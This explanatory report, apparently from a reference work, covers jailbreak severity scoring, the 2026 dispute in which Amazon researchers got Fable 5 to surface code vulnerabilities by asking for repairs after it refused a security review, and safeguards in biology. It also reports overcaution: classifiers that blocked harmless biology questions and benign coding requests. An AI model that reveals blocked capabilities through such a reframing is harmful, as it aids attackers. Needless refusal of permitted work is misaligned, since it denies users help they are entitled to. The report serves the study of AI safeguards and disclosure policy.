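| Breadth | How many distinct targets, tasks or kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
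| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success with a single prompt, or within a try or two |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

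Capability gain concerns expertise in attacking computers, while ease of weaponisation concerns expertise in handling language models. A jailbreak is high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation if it takes an expert prompter days to reproduce but then yields exploits that would impress a professional. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If only an expert can tell which of a model's answers work, the attacker still has to supply the judgement that the model was supposed to replace.

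Discoverability also has a middle level, for techniques that testers can find with standard effort (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). A trusted reporter keeping a technique secret is a weak reason to give it a low score, because someone else can find it independently, as happened with the EDK II flaw.

The four scores add up to an initial level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one before. With a hypothetical factor of three, a critical jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a low one.

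Adding scores may seem an odd way to get levels that multiply, but logarithms work like this. Suppose the harm from a jailbreak is roughly the product of what it adds to an attack, how many kinds of attack it covers, how easily people can use it and how far it has spread. Then

log(harm) = log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(ease) + log(spread)

If each score is the logarithm of a factor, adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the factors. Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic in spirit but does not present it this way.

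This also explains why only a zero for capability gain ends the scoring. A jailbreak that works on a single vulnerability has a breadth of one in the equation, and the logarithm of one is zero, so it scores zero for breadth but can still do harm. If a jailbreak gives the attacker no new capability, the product is zero however broad, easy or well known the technique is. Zero has no logarithm, so the scale needs a separate rule that rates such a jailbreak CJS-0. Without that rule, a well-known trick that unlocks nothing beyond textbook material could score high on the other three axes and look serious.

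The rule does not help when the capability gain is just above zero. A jailbreak with a slight capability gain and the top score on every other axis could get a higher total than one that produces expert-level exploits but is narrow, laborious and secret. To deal with this, Anthropic treats the calculated level as a minimum that assessors may raise. They might raise it if a single output, such as a new and well-hidden critical flaw in widely used software, is severe enough to need a response by itself, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. They might also raise it if no fix is possible in the near term, or if the jailbreak becomes materially worse when combined with other unresolved findings.

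Nobody may lower the final level below the calculated one. This should keep a developer from playing down a bad result, but the developer can still score the axes leniently.

Mitchell reports that Anthropic gives a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as an example of CJS-4. Anthropic rates an example of SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a website's input, as CJS-0 when it comes from common tutorials.

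Anthropic intends to use the scale to decide how fast to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as those attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems, it promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

### How the Log4Shell example works

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a widely used Java logging component. It let attackers run their own code on other people's servers and became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines jailbreaks that get a model to identify this flaw at different points in time.

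Two of the three examples are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model can find the Log4Shell flaw. The jailbreak then gives an attacker something unavailable elsewhere, which counts as a capability gain, so the scoring continues to the other axes. An assessor would also have grounds to raise the result, because Log4Shell was the kind of hidden critical flaw in widely used software that the draft describes.

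In the third example, someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it identifies the same flaw. By now the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. The capability gain is zero, so the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. The model does the same thing in all three examples, but the tools available to attackers have improved.

A CJS level is therefore valid only for the date it was assessed. It can fall because other companies' models improve, even if the developer fixes nothing. Open-weight models already answer many requests that frontier models refuse. Oathout and colleagues tried 1,849 cyber misuse prompts and found that the leading open-weight model produced a violation 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model did so less than 16% of the time. These figures do not measure capability gain, because a violation is not necessarily useful to an attacker. They do suggest that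 the baseline for ordinary attacks is already high.

This way of scoring is reasonable for a single jailbreak but creates a problem across the industry. If a rival's model with weak safeguards counts among the tools attackers already have, jailbreaks of every comparable model look less serious. Each developer could then correctly report a low capability gain, even though attackers could get the capability from any of their models.

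### Criticism and competing scales

CNAS proposed a scale for the US government to use on 26 June, days before Anthropic outlined its axes. The CNAS scale also has four axes: universality, unlocks, diffusion and depth. Universality resembles Anthropic's breadth. Unlocks covers how dangerous the output is, including whether people could already get it elsewhere, and diffusion covers how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

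Depth, which has no direct counterpart among Anthropic's axes, measures whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation or an agent's extended work. This matters because safeguards can catch an attack late, as they did in the ExploitBench runs. CNAS notes that the UK AI Security Institute needed hours to develop a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges and days to extend it to agents' work over many turns.

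Resilient Cyber describes Anthropic's axes as a solid foundation but warns that organisations could repeat the mistakes they made with CVSS. For years, American federal agencies set deadlines for fixing flaws by CVSS scores, which do not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach it. The government now bases deadlines on factors like these instead. The article argues that a jailbreak scale should also account for context, because a jailbroken customer service chatbot is far less dangerous than a jailbroken agent that controls a company's servers.

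In that example, someone turns another organisation's AI system against it. The CJS scale mainly concerns people who use their own accounts to get a model's help with attacks, where it matters less what the model is connected to. The point about exploitation applies better to the scale. Discoverability measures how easily attackers could get a technique, but none of the four axes measures whether they are using it. Anthropic mentions active use only in describing the most severe cases.

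Critics also object that developers would be grading themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies like to boast of surviving outside tests, so they have a reason to understate the severity of a successful one. They support the CJS scale and want other developers to join the work on it, but they also want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. Resilient Cyber would give the scale to a body such as OWASP, which is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. (The article's author is a founding member of that project.)

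In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), it grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and how easy they are to deploy. These criteria are close to three of Anthropic's axes. A common scale would let a government compare reports from different companies, but as long as the companies run it themselves, it would not answer the complaint that they grade themselves.

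### Testing safeguards with permission

Developers learn about many jailbreaks by asking people to look for them. Government testers do some of this work. After the Amazon report, for instance, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards on Fable 5. Independent researchers usually take part through bug bounties.

In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of unreleased safeguards meant to prevent help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It chose the participants, gave them early access through the bounty platform HackerOne, and moved them to a successor programme when the first ended that month. OpenAI runs a similar bounty.

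Participants in these programmes must keep their findings confidential. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic's rules forbid them to disclose any jailbreak outside the programme without its express consent, even after a fix, and that OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. Some secrecy is justified because anyone could use a published jailbreak until the developer fixes it, but this reason weakens after the fix. The agreements also leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

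The programme that Anthropic opened for Fable 5 in July 2026 is much less restrictive. Anyone may submit a cyber jailbreak through HackerOne without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other developers. However, the programme pays nothing, and Anthropic has written that a lack of well-paid channels could lead a malicious researcher to sell a jailbreak on the black market.

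Other developers may have no suitable channel for reporting jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they have. Google says fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it relies on the feedback buttons in its products, which don't let researchers describe a method. SpaceXAI provides an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

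Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some companies stay silent because a record of known risks could help people sue them later. They have no direct evidence that this explains any particular silence, which could also come from a small or disorganised team. They propose an independent clearing house modelled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. It would grade each jailbreak, alert every affected developer and the government at the same time, and let the finder publish after a fixed period. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that already sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, though developers do not have to respond.

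### Legal protection for testers

A developer's permission covers only the tests it describes. Testing a model without permission usually breaks the developer's usage policy, because the tester is trying to get forbidden output. Security programmes often include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that this promise may not clearly apply to jailbreaks, since many programmes explicitly exclude them.

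The US Department of Justice's 2022 policy against charging good-faith security researchers offers some reassurance, but it was written for flaws in computer systems. It is unclear whether persuading a model to write something forbidden counts as testing for one. The policy also guides only federal prosecutors, so a developer can still close a researcher's account or sue over a breach of its terms.

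## The "fix this code" dispute of June 2026

On 30 June 2026, Anthropic outlined its severity scale and announced that Fable 5 would return after an absence of more than two weeks. The US government had restricted the model on national security grounds after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past its safeguards. Officials considered the finding serious, while Anthropic considered it minor, and they had no agreed way to settle the disagreement.

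### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Before the release, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic as saying that the company had told the government about the launch several times and that officials had not objected.

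Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and offers Anthropic's models to its cloud customers. That week its researchers tested Fable and found a technique that they said gave users information useful for a cyberattack. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos, and he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies.

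Other accounts differ. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by thezvi, cites a Financial Times report that Jassy raised only broader concerns about frontier models. It is also unclear whether Amazon tested Fable on its own initiative. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). Axios reports that at least five other companies called officials.

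On Friday 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. An official told Axios that talks had begun early that day and gone on for hours. A source at Anthropic said the government had called at 1 p.m. and given the company 90 minutes, without explaining the threat. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technique was narrow, and the company did not withdraw the models. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access, even inside the United States. The order covered many of Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

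Lutnick apparently intended this. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Thezvi, Amodei told him the order meant Anthropic could not keep the model out, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

The letter relied on two legal powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows the Commerce Department to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the code, was not an export. Mayer Brown accepts that the models'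 reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for using those grounds to require licences for every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down.

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Commerce Department teams led the technical discussions. The National Security Agency, the Treasury, the national cyber director and the White House science office also took part, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

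On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that his letter did not mention any change for Fable. The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Foreign employees of these organizations and of Anthropic could also use the model. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials.

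Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. He based the decision on an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks.

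### What is public about the report

Most of the public information about Amazon's findings comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, to whom Anthropic showed the report. Both opposed the order, which the Commerce Department issued. Moussouris also sits on one of the department's technical advisory committees.

In her June article for Luta Security, Moussouris writes that the researchers used open-source code with published vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable refused. When they then asked the models to fix the code, Fable complied. The researchers took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the patches.

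Anthropic gave a similar account on the day of the order. The company said it had seen a demonstration of the technique, which identified a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it added that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Moussouris does not mention an exploit, but the two accounts may describe the same material. A test that triggers a flaw to check a patch is also a proof of concept. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* cites several people familiar with Amazon's concerns, who said the concerns centred on Fable's willingness to write proofs of concept. A critic of the model could call such a script exploit code, a defender could call it a patch test, and both could be right. How close the script was to a usable attack depends on the flaw, which neither account identifies.

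An unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking objected that Anthropic had chosen a "radical Democrat" to review the report. That objection is irrelevant to whether her description is accurate. thezvi wrote in mid-June that he had seen nobody claim she was lying or mistaken.

### The case against the order

Moussouris argues that the requests worked because they were defensive. A maintainer has to be able to ask a model to fix the bugs in a file, explain why the fix matters and write a test for it. She concludes that no developer can remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software. Export controls would not take the ability away from attackers, because the controls do not cover foreign and open-weight models. She expected many of these models to match Fable and Mythos within months.

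Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to lift the order. The letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", appeared on 14 June, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. Nearly 150 security leaders eventually signed it. They argued that the jailbreak had only enabled secure code review, which was not an offensive capability, and that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and the Chinese model Kimi could do the same. They wrote that it was dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders without a good reason while adversaries were advancing so quickly.

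Few if any signatories other than Moussouris had read the report, though Stamos had talked to technical staff involved in the dispute. The signatories also claimed in the letter that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and building exploits. Anthropic's Firefox tests suggest otherwise for exploits, which Mythos 5 built far more often than Opus 4.8. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, adds that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks on which the UK AI Security Institute tests hacking ability. The signatories had better support for their claim that what Amazon got out of Fable was not unique.

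Anthropic objected mainly to the government's standard. It suspected that no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and had said so at the launch. It had tried to make all but narrow jailbreaks difficult, and to catch the remaining ones by monitoring. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, no frontier developer could release a new one. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law setting out a fair, transparent process based on technical facts. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who thinks export limits on frontier models may sometimes be justified, made a similar criticism in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

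### The administration's case

David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, set out the administration's position on X the day after the order. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his account. Sacks said a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the guardrails that separate Fable from the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. According to him, the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the administration then imposed the controls reluctantly and wanted to lift them as soon as Anthropic fixed the problem. He denied any connection with the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

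Sacks also used Anthropic's own warnings against it. The company had said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for the general public and, by his account, had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. He thought a bypass that let people operate such a weapon was hard to call anything but serious.

This argument holds even if the Amazon researchers obtained nothing dangerous. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so only the safeguards keep the public from using Mythos's abilities. If a simple change of request defeats those safeguards within days of the launch, officials have reason to doubt that they will stop a determined foreign intelligence service. Thezvi, who opposed the order, illustrates the argument with a bear that escapes from its cage and only eats two flowers. The keeper should still worry that the bear got out.

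In response to the objection that the standard would stop every release, an official told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats, because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. Only models at or above that level would have to go through the government first. But this answer works only while few models have reached that level. Once several companies have such models, and all can be jailbroken in some narrow way, the government would have grounds under the standard to recall any of them.

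A White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof" (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026). The official did not say what the agency had concluded. The proof may have shown only that Fable had answered a blocked question, which is much easier to establish than that the answer would help an attacker.

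The administration may have had other reasons. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that it acted partly on a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak, and nobody has published evidence for it. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. Trust had also suffered when Anthropic added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that the government had already approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. If these concerns influenced the decision, a better answer about the jailbreak might not have changed it.

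Anthropic also probably could not have fixed the problem when the government asked. It had a 90-minute deadline that afternoon, and the only way to comply was to take the model down. The company spent the next two and a half weeks reviewing the evidence, training a new classifier and having the government test it. Thezvi thinks Anthropic should have taken the model down under protest and argued its case afterwards, given how much power the White House had over the company.

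### Amazon's position

Amazon did not publicly call for the controls. A spokesperson said only that governments often ask large cloud providers about security risks and that the company does not share details of those discussions.

Amazon made its fullest public statement when the controls ended. In AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, Amy Herzog, the chief information security officer of Amazon's cloud business, writes that the guardrails' most important purpose is to keep adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research". She argues that defenders should get powerful models first so they have a chance to protect their systems. Herzog says that Amazon's testers helped Anthropic improve Fable's protections, and that with these protections the model gives adversaries no significant new security capabilities.

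The post does not describe the technique or how dangerous Amazon thought it was. Herzog's stated aim fits Anthropic's account, because finding a few simple, known flaws is not deep research. Amazon may still have worried that the same request would work on code with deeper flaws.

### Whether it was a bypass

A safeguard stopped Fable from searching the code for security flaws, but the researchers then got the model to identify flaws by asking for repairs. Moussouris says that the technique was not a bypass, and thezvi calls it the system working as intended. Both views are hard to accept because Fable had refused the first request. Anthropic itself refers to "the reported bypass" and describes the behaviour as a borderline case that the safeguards blocked as a precaution, although it was unlikely to be dangerous.

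This was a minor jailbreak, inside the safety margin, if the term covers any prompting that yields something the developer meant to block. It probably was not a jailbreak if the term requires deception, because the researchers told the model what they wanted it to do, and it did it. However, they were deliberately looking for a way past the safeguards, which an ordinary maintainer typing the same words would not have been doing.

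The rule has a flaw that the dispute over the word obscures. A model has to find a vulnerability before it can fix it, and, as Kahn notes, an attacker could use the same process to spot flaws in code. Anyone who compares the repaired file with the original can see what changed. A safeguard that blocks searches for flaws but allows repairs therefore reveals much of the information it is meant to withhold. Anthropic could make the rule consistent by restricting repairs, as it did in July, or by allowing searches, as it did for source code in September with Fable 5.1.

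### Whether it gave attackers anything new

In Anthropic's tests, less capable models, including GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7, also found the flaws that Fable had identified. Anthropic tried eight models on the exploit demonstration, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and Stamos reached the same conclusion after talking to people involved. Neither Amazon nor the administration has published anything that contradicts it.

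This is good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers no uplift, but weaker evidence about the technique. The researchers used known flaws and flaws they had planted, and Anthropic described those it had seen as relatively simple. If several models can solve an easy problem, that does not show which is best at hard ones. Asked to fix code, Fable might also repair a subtle flaw that every weaker model would have missed, and an attacker could then find that flaw by comparing the original and repaired code.

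Thezvi proposes an experiment to test whether Amazon's technique gives uplift. It would use real, unpatched software with a flaw that Mythos has found and exploited but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who does not know where the flaw is would attack the software with Fable, using Amazon's technique, and others would try with the two weaker models. If the person with Fable does no better than the others, the technique gives no uplift. Anthropic, Amazon and the government all had the models needed for this test, but none has published a result.

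Thezvi expects the test would find nothing. An attacker would still have to work out what the patch changed and build the exploit, which is where Mythos has its greatest advantage over other models. That is a reasonable guess about complete attacks, but a hidden vulnerability in widely used software is valuable to a skilled attacker even without an exploit. In July, Anthropic still wanted to stop Fable from finding flaws that other models could not find.

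After the Hugging Face breach, Sacks argued that American models should not be limited on tasks Chinese models can do. That argument fits poorly with the order he had defended, because, according to Anthropic, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could reproduce both the findings and the exploit demonstration in Amazon's report.

### Applying the severity scale

Anthropic outlined its scale after the order and published the draft in July, so the scale could not have guided anyone on 12 June. Anthropic had also just lost its main product over a disputed jailbreak, which gave it a reason to design a scale on which such a jailbreak would score low. The four axes still help show what the two sides disagreed about.

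| Axis | Public evidence | Probable score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration | Zero, or just above it |
| Breadth | The technique worked on several pieces of code, but only for one kind of task | Low to medium |
| Ease of weaponisation | The request was simple, but the test scripts took several manual steps | Medium |
| Discoverability | Programmers make such requests every day, and press reports repeated this one from 15 June | High |

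These scores are estimates based on public descriptions. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy the technique is to discover. If the gain is slightly above zero, the other three axes count, and the total could reach a low or medium level.

The result therefore depends on how assessors measure capability gain. Under Anthropic's outline, they check whether existing tools can reach "the same capability as the jailbroken model". That capability could mean what Fable produced in Amazon's tests, which other models matched, or what Fable could produce if someone used the technique on harder code. Finding out the latter would require thezvi's experiment. The administration's concern about safeguards makes sense only under the second reading. The draft would be more useful to a government if it specified which reading applies when the tests cover only easy cases.

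Even the second reading would not by itself justify the order. An untested possibility of serious uplift is a good reason to run an urgent test, and perhaps to withdraw Fable for a few days while it runs. It is a weaker reason to cut off Mythos 5 as well. Anthropic had deliberately given selected defenders that model with fewer safeguards, so they did not need Amazon's technique. The order interrupted their search for flaws in critical software for two weeks or more.

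### The new classifier

Anthropic worked with the government to train an additional classifier that recognises and blocks the behaviour in Amazon's report. It stops the technique in over 99% of cases. In a very small share of cases, Fable may still reveal something, but according to Anthropic, not in enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also makes Fable block harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say by how much.

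Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence. Anthropic then blocked the technique, so her first claim was too strong, at least for requests like those in the report. The 99% figure covers only that technique and is little evidence about other ways to get the same help. Anthropic admitted that the fix did weaken the model for defence. In July, Moussouris wrote for Luta Security that every American developer was now under pressure to adopt oversensitive guardrails to avoid being singled out for export controls.

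The classifier does little to prevent users from finding the vulnerabilities described in the report. When it blocks a request, the request normally goes to Opus 4.8, which according to Anthropic can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. The block helps only where Fable would have found something that Opus would miss. For most everyday bugs, it just means that a slightly weaker model does the work. This limits both the benefit of the block and the harm to defenders, except for those who connect to Fable through their own software and have not set up a fallback.

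Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, one part of the department had restricted Fable because of safeguards that another part rated highly. Both could be right, since strong safeguards can still have a gap, but the testers' opinion would have been useful to Lutnick before he signed the letter.

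By September, Anthropic's policy had moved towards Moussouris's position. Fable 5.1 may do source-code work for anyone, including most of what Amazon's researchers had obtained in June, even though it is more capable than the model they used. Anthropic still blocks exploits, so whether the single demonstration in the report would be allowed depends on how much it did.

### The comparison with the Wassenaar controls

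Moussouris compares the order with an earlier attempt to control hacking tools. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement under which the United States and dozens of other countries coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use technology. In 2013 its members added controls on "intrusion software". Moussouris writes that the wording was so broad that it unintentionally covered disclosing vulnerabilities, responding to attacks and coordinating defence. Sending urgent details of a flaw to a colleague abroad could have required an export licence. She served on the American expert group that spent years renegotiating the text and eventually won exemptions for defensive activity.

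The comparison is apt in one important respect, because both measures defined what they restricted in technical terms and so also restricted people who used it for defence. Both also distinguished between people by nationality, although security teams and software projects are often international. Under the June order, an American company could not have let a Canadian employee use Fable to repair its own code. According to reports that thezvi quotes, the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption for British users and the administration refused.

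The two cases differ in how the controls could affect attackers. Knowledge of a flaw can spread by email, and a government can do little to stop a criminal from sending it. Fable runs on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners control, so the company could cut off every user, including attackers, in one evening. Moussouris's claim that restricting the models does nothing to impede attackers is therefore too strong. It holds for work that other available models do equally well, which by her account and Anthropic's includes everything in the report. Defenders who lost Fable could also still do that work with Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. The critics' argument that Fable was not unique therefore weakens both the case for the order and their claims about the damage the order did. The loss of Mythos was probably more harmful, since its approved users had no equal substitute for the hardest work.

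The order also applied to only one company and lasted 18 days, while the 2013 Wassenaar wording took years to correct. The classifier that followed is closer to Moussouris's example, because it stayed in place after the emergency and slowed ordinary defensive work to block something that resembled an attack.

The Wassenaar negotiators solved their problem by exempting defensive activities. This works for governments because they can investigate afterwards whether someone who claimed the exemption was telling the truth. A classifier screening a request to fix some code cannot do that, so Anthropic cannot simply add the same exemption to Fable. On 26 June, the Commerce Department partly solved the problem by exempting named organisations and their staff, whatever they were working on. This avoided judging each request, but it excluded every defender who was not on the list.

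## Why biological capabilities are guarded differently

Anthropic restricts Fable's help with biology more tightly than its help with security. Since September 2026, anyone has been allowed to ask Fable to search source code for flaws, but a virologist who asks it for help with professional research still gets an answer from a weaker model.

### What Fable blocks in biology

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, its classifiers blocked almost all biology requests. AIChief, drawing on reporting by The Verge, said Fable declined to explain what causes hay fever or how asthma medicine works, but answered "what is cancer". Opus 4.8, the fallback model at the time, usually answered accurately. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* adds that some users' sessions stopped during harmless work.

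Blocking the hay fever question protected nobody, because the answer is in any encyclopedia and the fallback gave it anyway. Anthropic blocked such questions because it did not yet have a classifier that could reliably separate them from dangerous ones. Anthropic says the alternative was to withhold the whole model for weeks or months, including from people who would never ask it about biology.

In August the company replaced the classifier. It rewrote the rules for what to block, described the harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. In its tests, these changes cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 could now interpret lab results, explain symptoms, teach biology and give doctors more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then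 was Opus 5.

The 85% drop in fallbacks is weak evidence of any change for researchers. If professional research stayed blocked and total fallbacks still fell that far, most of the original fallbacks must have come from everyday questions. In September, Anthropic described the figure more narrowly, as the drop in how often harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine trigger the safeguards. A virologist's blocked request does not count as a false positive, because Anthropic meant to block it.

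Anthropic has kept this division since. In late August the company offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but said biologists and chemists would still be limited to Opus models. Fable 5.1 did not change that, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* confirms that flagged biology requests still go to Opus 5. The two fields compare as follows in late 2026.

| | Security | Biology |
|---|---|---|
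| Open to everyone on Fable | Searches of source code for flaws, repairs and their tests | Health questions, education, many clinical tasks |
| Sent to a weaker model | Penetration tests, exploits, searches of compiled programs | Professional research and drug development, including virology, toxicology and molecular design |
| Usual fallback | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Route for professionals | Cyber Verification Program | Life Sciences Verification Program |

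The restrictions have little effect on science as a whole, and nearly all of the burden falls on people who work in the life sciences. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards.

### The argument for stricter limits

The argument for treating biology more strictly rests on four claims. Misuse could cause an irreversible catastrophe. People can't be patched the way software can. Security has an established practice of disclosing flaws so they get fixed, but biology has no equivalent for dangerous discoveries. Finally, the strongest models may significantly help an attacker. If all four are true, a developer should accept wrongly blocking many more legitimate requests in biology than in security.

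More severe harm justifies blocking requests at a lower probability of misuse. If allowing a harmful request is a million times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the threshold for blocking falls to about a one-in-a-million chance of harm. A disease that spreads from person to person could plausibly do damage on that scale. A toxin harms only the people exposed to it, so the same reasoning gives much weaker support for blocking toxicology.

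The worst cases in biology are worse than those in computer security because an epidemic may continue after everyone knows its cause, while engineers can usually restore power and rebuild computers after a cyberattack. Cyberattacks can still be disastrous. Like pathogens, computer worms spread by themselves, and an attack on a power grid or a hospital can kill people. Many ordinary misuses of biology would do less harm than a serious cyberattack.

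The claim about patching exaggerates how easy it is to repair software. The EDK II flaw stayed in servers for months after its discovery, and a device whose maker has gone out of business may never get a fix. People can get vaccines and treatments, but these take far longer to develop, test and deliver than a software update, and nobody can copy them to a billion people overnight. An owner can unplug a machine that has no patch, whereas keeping people apart is slow and very costly.

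So the difference is in speed and reach, and it nearly disappears for some equipment. A developer that accepts this claim should also be stricter about attacks on systems that owners can't easily repair. Anthropic's July rule on industrial control systems came close to doing this.

The two fields differ more clearly on disclosure. Someone who finds a software flaw can report it to a maintainer, who can remove it, but there is no maintainer to tell about a change that would make a virus more dangerous. Publishing the finding may help public health laboratories recognise such a virus if it appears naturally, but it doesn't remove the danger, and it also shows everyone else that the change works.

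Some biological findings, however, do point to something people can fix. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes a Microsoft study of the screening that companies apply to orders for synthetic DNA. The study tested whether AI tools could disguise sequences that the screening should catch. This was close to a penetration test, because screening software can be improved. The researchers limited access to some of their data and tools, which could have helped people evade the screening.

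Reporting security flaws also works less well in practice than the argument implies, as the backlog of unfixed flaws shows. But each of those flaws could be fixed, and reporting it is the first step.

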